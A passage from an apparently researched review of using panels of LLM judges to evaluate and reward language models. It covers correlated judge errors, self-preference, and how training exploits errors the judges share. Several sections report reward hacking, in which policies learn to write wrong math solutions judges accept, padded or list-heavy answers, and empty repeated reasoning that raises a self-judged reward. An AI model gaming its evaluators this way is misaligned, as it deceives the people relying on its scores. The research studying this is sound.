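| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. Part of the gap came from GPT-4's prompt, since its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink the task. The panel's lead over its own best member was tiny, and on HotpotQA Haiku did better alone. But the panel was close to the best small judge on every set, and because that judge varied from set to set, a developer without human labels would not have known which one to choose.

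The panel had a clearer lead on a harder task, ranking chatbots by the quality of their answers. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, against 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. On one set of questions, each judge overrated the model it was based on more than it overrated any other, and combining judges from different companies reduced this bias.

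A developer can build a panel from one judge by asking it the same question several times. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, combined repeated scoring with criteria written for each type of task. They reached 85.8% accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for evaluators, which was 13.5 points above their baseline. Small models gained the most from repeated scoring, but it averages out only the random part of a judge's error.

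### A panel of judges inside training

Verga and colleagues used their panel only to evaluate finished models. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, used panels of judges to provide the reward signal for training. (Soumik's study of judge bias is a separate paper with the same main title.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge rated each response using a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. The training algorithm generated eight responses to each prompt and reinforced the ones with above-average rewards.

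The choice of training judge mattered a lot for medical performance. On the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, a test of health conversations that an LLM judge grades against rubrics, the untrained model scored 0.257. After training with one of five judges, the score ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini.

Their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), combines two judges in a way that takes account of how sure each judge is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Liu and colleagues could read off the probability p(k) that a judge gave to each rating k from 1 to 5. From these they calculated

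expected rating: E = Σ k·p(k)

variance: Var = Σ (k − E)²·p(k)

confidence: c = 1/(1 + Var)

The reward is the average of the two judges' expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, while the other is evenly split between 1 and 3. The first has an expected rating of 4 and a confidence of 1. The second has an expected rating of 2, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The weighted average is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5, or about 3.3, compared with a plain mean of 3.

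RaRE also drops responses on which the judges strongly disagree. If their ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale (30% in the medical runs, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the response receives the average reward of the remaining responses to that prompt, so it has no effect on the policy. This rule would drop the response in the example, which has a gap of 2 points. The rule fits well with Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, since a large disagreement means that at least one of the judges is far off.

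GPT-4o-mini graded the main HealthBench results and was also one of the two judges in the winning panel. A policy trained to score well with GPT-4o-mini could therefore have an unfair advantage. To check this, Liu and colleagues had the saved responses regraded by GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different company that was not used in training. The table shows both sets of scores, with 95% intervals for the first. Liu and colleagues did not report a second score for two variants.

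| Reward during training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 (0.286–0.307) | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 (0.328–0.349) | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 (0.329–0.349) | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 (0.297–0.317) | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with drop rule | 0.347 (0.337–0.357) | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 (0.320–0.339) | – |
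| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted with drop rule | 0.364 (0.353–0.374) | 0.355 |

The plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek did better than Gemini alone but worse than DeepSeek alone. With the drop rule added, the pair did better than DeepSeek only when GPT-4o-mini did the grading. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded, DeepSeek alone still did better.

The full method with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored highest under both graders, beating the best single judge by 2.5 points under one and 2.3 under the other (counting 0.01 as a point). The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone lost 3.1 points when the grader changed, which suggests that it had partly learned its own judge's quirks. The policy trained with the full method lost only 0.9. This is probably the best evidence so far that a panel can protect a policy from such quirks. The judging cost $4.46 for a training run, compared with $18.42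 for the larger GPT-4o as a single judge, which produced a worse policy.

The reason the method works is less clear. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting without the drop rule scored 0.330, and the drop rule without confidence weighting scored 0.295. Both scores are lower than either judge's alone, yet confidence weighting and the drop rule together scored 0.364. The score also changed sharply with the threshold. On the half of the HealthBench prompts set aside for tuning, a threshold of 30% gave 0.365 and one of 25% gave 0.235. Such jumps could mean that the method needs careful tuning, or that results vary a lot between training runs. The intervals in the table don't show which, because they come from resampling the test prompts and leave out variation between runs.

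The drop rule also discards cases in which one judge is right. In one example, the rubric required a response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 to a response arguing that overriding the refusal could be justified, while a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. In runs with this pair, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating for 99.6% of the dropped responses, so much of the disagreement came from one judge being more lenient. Liu and colleagues warn that the rule could remove responses where a single judge correctly noticed a safety problem.

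The gain in science was much smaller. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, scored against an answer key rather than by a judge. On half of the questions, RaRE averaged 0.412 over five training runs, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also tested one trained policy per method on all 198 questions, with the answer options in ten different orders. RaRE scored 39.3% (interval 37.6–41.1), the best single judges 38.4% (37.3–39.5 for GPT-4o-mini) and the untrained model 37.0% (36.0–37.9). The test may be poor at revealing differences between judges, since training barely improved the score.

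Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found a larger benefit on reasoning tasks with a different kind of panel. They studied training without an outside evaluator, where a policy answers each question several times and is rewarded for answers that match its own majority. When the policy is confidently wrong, this reinforces the mistake. Tan and colleagues pooled the answers of several policies during training, so that no policy was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Together with changes to the reward and to the selection of responses, this improved results by 6.2% over the best single-policy method and came within 3.6% of training with known correct answers.

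Their controlled experiments also support the cautious aggregation rules. With total reward error held constant, overrating wrong answers did more damage than underrating correct ones, because it pushes the policy towards wrong answers rather than only weakening the push towards correct ones. A rule such as taking the minimum score increases underrating but reduces the more harmful overrating.

### Which judges make a good panel

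The results for plain means suggest that the members of a panel should be about equally good. Suppose that the errors of two evaluators average zero, with variance σ₁² for the better one and σ₂² for the worse one. The variance of their mean is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

The mean beats the better evaluator only if the variance of its error is less than σ₁², the better evaluator's error variance. With uncorrelated errors, this holds as long as the worse evaluator's variance is less than three times the better one's. The limit falls to about 1.9 times at a correlation of 0.4 and about 1.2 times at 0.8, so evaluators with more correlated errors have to be closer in accuracy. Gemini and DeepSeek may have been too unequal for averaging to help, although a trained policy's score is only indirect evidence of its judge's accuracy.

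The judges should also be good at different things. For example, if two judges have independent errors, and one has an error variance of 1 on medical questions and 9 on legal ones while the other has the reverse, their mean has a variance of 2.5 on both topics. That is half the judges' average of 5, but still higher than the variance of 1 from using the better judge for each topic. An aggregation rule that gives the better judge 90% of the weight on each topic reduces the variance to 0.9. Such a rule needs some sign of which judge to trust, and RaRE uses the judges' own confidence.

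DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini fit this description well. Policies trained with each had almost identical overall HealthBench scores, but those trained with DeepSeek did better on four of the seven themes, including emergency referrals and communication, while those trained with GPT-4o-mini did better on the other three, including data tasks and expressing uncertainty. The policy trained with the full method beat both on all seven. Of the evidence for panels, this result is the closest to how wind and solar complement each other, though the strengths here vary by topic rather than by season.

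The two judges also shared a bias toward longer responses. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the untrained model's responses averaged about 1,600 characters. Training with GPT-4o-mini alone raised the average to about 3,900, and training with DeepSeek alone to about 4,300. Much of the extra length seems to have been padding, because adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run brought the average back to about 1,800 characters without lowering the score. Confidence weighting can't correct a shared bias toward padding, and the drop rule won't catch it because the judges agree.

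## The objection that evaluators trained on similar data make the same mistakes

The main objection to panels of AI judges is that the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that the whole panel shares. Language models learn from much of the same internet text, and many also learn from each other's output. For example, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini come from different companies, yet policies trained with either one learned to write much longer answers. How serious this problem is depends on how strongly judges' errors are correlated in practice, and on whether developers can lower the correlation by choosing judges well.

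### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's study of nine judges is the most direct measurement of shared mistakes. The judges came from seven model families (each a series of related models from one developer) and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tests used natural language inference, in which a judge typically reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each item already had answers from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common answer as correct. Each test used 1,000 items, split equally among those on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

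On the main dataset, MNLI, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs. The effective number of judges was therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time alone. The table includes two more inference datasets and RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

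| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Adding more judges barely helps. Li and colleagues tested 32 judges on the same three inference datasets and got effective numbers between 1.97 and 2.23 when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The panel looks somewhat better by a measure that allows for human disagreement. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, a good panel should split about the same way, and by that standard the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people.

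Part of any such correlation comes from difficulty, because even two judges with nothing in common will tend to make errors on the same hard items. Kohli tested how much difficulty explains in several ways, using human disagreement to measure it. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the mean correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, roughly the level that difficulty alone would produce. The 94% prediction already allowed for three levels of difficulty. With ten levels, difficulty still explained only 13.5% of the accuracy gap on MNLI and at most about a third on any of the inference datasets. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

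These tests can't rule out that some items are easy for people but hard for language models. This matters mainly to anyone trying to build a better panel, because no choice of language models would help with items that mislead all of them. With an existing panel, averaging fails whether or not people find the items easy.

The mean correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 when Kohli rephrased the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether the judges reasoned similarly or just did worse on the same items.

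People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies error correlations of only about 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the overall spread of human answers instead of following ten particular people across items, so the estimate misses habits that a real group of ten might share. The comparison also favours people because the correct answer is whatever most of the same annotators chose. If most of them misread a sentence, the misreading counts as correct and all the judges that read it properly are marked wrong.

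### Stronger models have more similar errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem across more than 350 models. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, the 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average for 349 models was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

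They then used regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered much more, since two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which gives more details about each model, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6.

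Accurate models might give the same wrong answer for reasons other than similar training data. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and a strong model that can rule out the implausible ones has fewer left to choose from. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, because two strong models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong.

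Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for accuracy in another way. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure, called CAPA, is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

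Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models of equal accuracy. If the models assign average probabilities a₁ and a₂ to the correct answers, and each question has m options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

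The second term covers cases in which both models happen to choose the same wrong option. Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions. If both are 90% accurate, chance agreement, the rate expected from independent models, is 81.3% and their similarity is 0.46. If both are 50% accurate, chance agreement falls to 33.3% and their similarity rises to 0.85.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and on one of them, MMLU-Pro, it rose in all 14 subjects. The models in all these studies are at least about a year old, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued in today's much stronger models.

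Judges also favour models similar to themselves. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, nine judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This is probably because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct when another model gives it.

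### Mixing model families

Choosing judges from different companies may do little to prevent shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most highly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). The two pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average for the rest. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

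*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also reports a surprising result. The experiment included judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. Of any two different models, a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made the most similar errors, rather than the two Qwen models of different sizes. The paper presents this as an observation from a handful of set-ups rather than a general law.

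Where mixing families does lower the correlation, the benefit can still be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

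probability that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, a false claim has a 9.8% chance of being accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that chance to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but making each model slightly more accurate, so that it accepts 15% of false claims, reduces it to 6.8%.

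The measured effect was even smaller. When Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the mean correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, mixing families didn't lower the rate at all. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would gain far more from testing particular pairs than from checking who made the models.

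Combining different model families is still better than using one family several times. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used judges to check whether product descriptions supported statements about colour, weight and other attributes. Three judges from three families, each with one prompt, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three different prompts.

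A company's name is also a poor guide to a model's origins. Kim and colleagues found that, on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

### Where shared errors come from

Overlapping pretraining text is probably the most common explanation for shared mistakes, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping data, similar preference training and similar architectures as possible causes, but doesn't test any of them. Forecasting errors would be correlated even without these causes. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by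 90 percentage points in the same direction, even though neither made a mistake.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) comes closest to a controlled test of how pretraining affects "herding", the tendency of reward models to make the same mistakes. It compared reward models that started from the same pretrained model with others whose pretraining had used a different random seed. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed substantially less. When one reward model gave a response the highest score out of many, the others from the same pretraining run overrated that response too. So some shared errors originate in pretraining, before the reward models are trained on preference data. The pretraining runs differed in seed but not in text, so the experiment doesn't show how much models pretrained on different text would differ.

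Architecture seems to matter less. Most language models are transformers, and Goel and colleagues compared some with Falcon3 Mamba, which uses a different design. Its errors resembled those of the same developer's transformer more than those of other companies' transformers, which suggests that the similarity comes from training data and methods. The comparison was small, covering four models in two versions each.

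The later stages of training may make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, than among base models. For example, the CAPA similarity between the Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 transformers was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. But CAPA depends on models' confidence as well as on which answers they prefer, so if instruction tuning makes models more confident, that alone could raise the score.

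Goel and colleagues also checked whether difficulty explained the trend, ranking questions by how many models got them wrong. Similarity was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, with a slight rise for the hardest. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, as Kohli's tests also suggested. Neither study identifies the main cause, and Goel and colleagues call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

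The causal evidence is better for synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes and another trains on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested 32 judges, gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score measures how much better students do when the model that taught them is also the judge. If each of two students wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is 20%.

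The score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral-7B as the student, but about zero with GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect isn't universal. Li, Sun and colleagues then used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to vary the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

| Relationship between judge and data source | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
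| Close relatives, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| More distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying for panels, because the preference barely weakened over two rounds of training. Leakage also grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Much of what the students acquired was style. In a later test, rewriting their answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

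These experiments measured how judges treat students, not how the errors of two judges are correlated. But a judge trained on another judge's answers is also a student, so it would probably pick up some of the same preferences. Two companies that each trained a judge on GPT-4o's output could end up with similar judges, even if the companies had never dealt with each other.

Similar preference data is harder to assess. Two companies that collect human comparisons in the same way may well end up with the same bias, such as favouring long answers. In another of Li, Sun and colleagues' tests, student models were trained on the large models' preferences between pairs of answers instead of on answers the large models had written, and the leakage score was only 5.2%. That suggests student models pick up less of a large model's taste from its preferences than from its writing, at least with the one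 training method they tried.

Judges also favour models from their own family when neither model was deliberately trained on the other's output. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of those families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about 50% support, counting ties as half, while the other three judges gave them only 42%, so the Yi judge favoured its own family. Measured this way, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families and was 6.7 points overall. It didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human ratings of the answers.

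Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, judges gave each word fragment about twice the probability when a model from their own family had written it. Including predictability in the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They describe this as an association, not a cause, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more likely to be favored by the judge.

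Experiments have isolated two of the suspected causes: the pretraining run and training on another model's output. The evidence on overlapping text, preference data and architecture is correlational. All of these causes push evaluators' errors in the same direction, whereas Europe's wind and sun peak in different seasons for physical reasons. Even the least similar pair of judges in Kohli's panel had an error correlation of +0.16. Better models have also tended to make more similar mistakes, while better turbines and solar panels don't bring the windy and sunny seasons closer together.

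### What a panel still adds

Defenders of panels can point out that the best single judge is an unfair comparison. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%. The best judge changed with the task, as in Verga and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad judge when there is no labelled data to test the judges on. If there is, the case for Kohli's panel is weak, since the best judge beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of the four datasets.

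Scarinci and colleagues got a better result for panels under similar conditions. Their 21 combinations of model and prompt had a mean error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet no single combination did better than the majority, which matched the final labels 95.0% of the time. That figure is inflated, because they accepted most labels without human review when the majority agreed with the original label. An expert who checked 400 of those cases overturned 3% of them, so the panel was probably still quite accurate. The task was also easier than Kohli's, where people often disagreed, and a low effective number of judges matters less when each judge is usually right.

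The evidence also comes mostly from classification and multiple-choice questions, while developers mainly need judges for open-ended answers. Kohli accepts that the correlation may be different there. It could easily be higher, since judges also share preferences in style and format that multiple-choice tests don't reveal. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, the differences between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical pairs of models from different companies. But rating CVs is a matter of judgment, and if the human raters were unusually strict, every model would seem to make the same error on the CVs those raters marked down.

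A correlation of 0.4 is still far from 1. By the formula for the variance of a mean, averaging nine judges with Kohli's correlation removes 54% of a single judge's error variance. Averaging three removes 41%, so a small panel provides most of the benefit with a third as many judges. The objection is therefore much stronger against large panels than against small ones. It is also stronger against relying on a panel's unanimous verdicts than against averaging its scores to reduce noise.

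Developers can also choose judges by their measured errors instead of by who made them. The best five of Kohli's nine judges had an effective number of 2.17, practically the same as all nine. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, which had mostly duplicated each other, and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels' errors were 25% to 56% more diverse by one measure, and the panels were also 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

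Accuracy still matters more than diversity in some settings. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers as a group hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of older and newer models. Replacing a strong judge with a weaker one to add variety can therefore make the combined result worse, and a developer needs labelled examples to tell which swaps will help.

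## The objection that training seeks out shared errors

The weather doesn't react to the grid, but a policy under training moves towards whatever its evaluators score highly, including responses that all of them overrate. Shared errors that were rare at first can therefore become common during training.

Averaging evaluators' scores shrinks an error made by one evaluator but not an error they all share, so training moves the policy more strongly towards shared errors. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of a policy's responses contains a certain flaw, that responses are otherwise equally good, and that the reward is the mean score of five evaluators. If one evaluator overrates the flaw by a point, the mean rises by 0.2. If all five do, it rises by 1. Under the usual training objective, a reward of r multiplies a response's weight by e^(r/λ), where λ is the penalty strength. With λ = 0.1, the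 flaw's weight is multiplied by about 7 when one evaluator overrates it and by about 22,000 when all five do. The flaw ends up in 0.07% of responses in the first case and in 69% in the second.

### How far a search can overstate quality

Afrin and Shihab calculated how much a panel can overrate the winner in best-of-K selection. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates, so a limit on the largest error also limits the overrating. In their calculation, z is the panel's mean error on a response, leaving out any constant offset for the prompt, and v is the variance of z. They assume that errors have light tails, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of e^(tz) is at most e^(t²v/2) for every number t.

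For positive t, e raised to the power of t times the largest error is one of the K values of e^(tz). It is therefore no larger than their sum, which averages at most K·e^(t²v/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e raised to the power of t times the expected largest error is also at most K·e^(t²v/2). Taking natural logarithms and dividing by t gives

expected largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

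The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K/v), and substituting that value gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

The table applies this to evaluators that each have an error variance of 1, with v calculated from the formula for the variance of a mean. Kohli measured the correlation of 0.39 among nine LLM judges. The last column shows the number of candidates at which each panel's bound would reach 3.7, the bound for a single evaluator with 1,000 candidates.

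| Panel | v | Bound at K = 1,000 | Candidates for a bound of 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1 | 3.7 | 1,000 |
| Nine independent evaluators | 0.11 | 1.2 | 10²⁷ |
| Nine evaluators, correlation 0.39 | 0.46 | 2.5 | 3.6 million |
| Infinitely many, correlation 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 49 million |

Nine correlated evaluators cut the bound by only a third, compared with two-thirds if they were independent, and adding more evaluators with the same correlation would never bring it below 2.3. Even so, the correlated panel can withstand a search thousands of times larger than a single evaluator can.

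These are upper bounds, and the overstatement is usually smaller because some of the winner's high score reflects real quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. They also proved that, on average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound. In the simulations, this shortfall never exceeded 12% of that limit.

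The assumption of light tails is harder to defend. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10, and one response in a million is worthless but gets a 10. That response adds only 10²/1,000,000, or 0.0001, to the variance of the judge's errors, so no realistic sample of responses would reveal it. But a policy that learns to produce that response can be overrated by 10 points every time. If the errors were normally distributed with a variance of 1, an error that large would be far rarer than one in a million.

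Afrin and Shihab's proof also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors stay equally well behaved given what the search has already found. Training can break that condition, because a policy that has found one overrated response tends to write more like it. Afrin and Shihab state that their result does not cover training in which the policy and the evaluators change together.

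### Which errors a policy finds first

A policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes writes a response that triggers the error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using single judges that marked answers to mathematics problems and sometimes accepted worthless ones. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each kind of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. In their main experiment, the policy learned to exploit a judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the kind the policy produced most often came first in only two.

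The time before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to the product. Lyu and colleagues didn't test panels, but their rule suggests how much a panel could delay exploitation. Suppose five judges each accept a certain worthless answer on 20% of prompts, and the majority decides. If they err independently, the majority accepts it on 5.8% of prompts, so exploitation should start about three and a half times later than with one judge. If they all err on the same prompts, the majority accepts it on 20% of prompts, and exploitation should start no later than with one judge.

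Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy beforehand to produce the worthless answers. Without this step, the policy almost never produced them, and it exploited nothing in 300 training steps. Some errors that a whole panel shares may therefore never matter, because no policy produces the answers that would trigger them.

Many errors are easy to come across, however. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics with judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters and three judges from the Qwen2.5 family. A wrong solution counts as accepted if it scores above a threshold that let through 80% of correct solutions before training.

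| Judge size | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Accuracy on new problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

The judges did not change, but the policy came to write the kinds of wrong solution that they accept. Estimates of v made before training have the same weakness, because they are based on the panel's errors on responses that the policy will later stop writing. The stronger judge held up much better, which suggests that replacing a weak judge may sometimes help more than adding others like it.

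### Faults that every reward model shared

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) is the best-known early test of panels under this kind of pressure. Researchers at Google pretrained five copies of T5, a language model that is now old and small, each with a different random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then build panels of five whose members came from different pretraining runs, and panels whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

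The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. On a summarisation task, the largest ones were right about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The models disagreed more about the responses of a policy trained against one of them.

That disagreement made panels useful, especially the more varied ones. In best-of-K selection on the summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for panels whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for panels whose members also differed in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with panels whose members differed in pretraining.

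The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the panels' errors. When the researchers used a different language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking than they had found with the larger model.

They also looked for changes in how the trained policies wrote, and found several that no panel prevented:

- A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers had that format, and people had not favoured it.
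- A policy trained to write good summaries doubled their length and copied passages about twice as long from the original.
- A policy trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting a number wrong.

In each case, all the reward models scored the change as an improvement. The researchers suggest that training pushes responses far from anything in the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

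### A panel that rewarded empty reasoning

Judges from different companies might seem less likely to share such faults than five copies of one model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on school mathematics by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the first version, the model being trained evaluated its own answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

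With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The policy began to write formulaic reasoning that had little to do with the problem. It repeated its final answer many times or wrote phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

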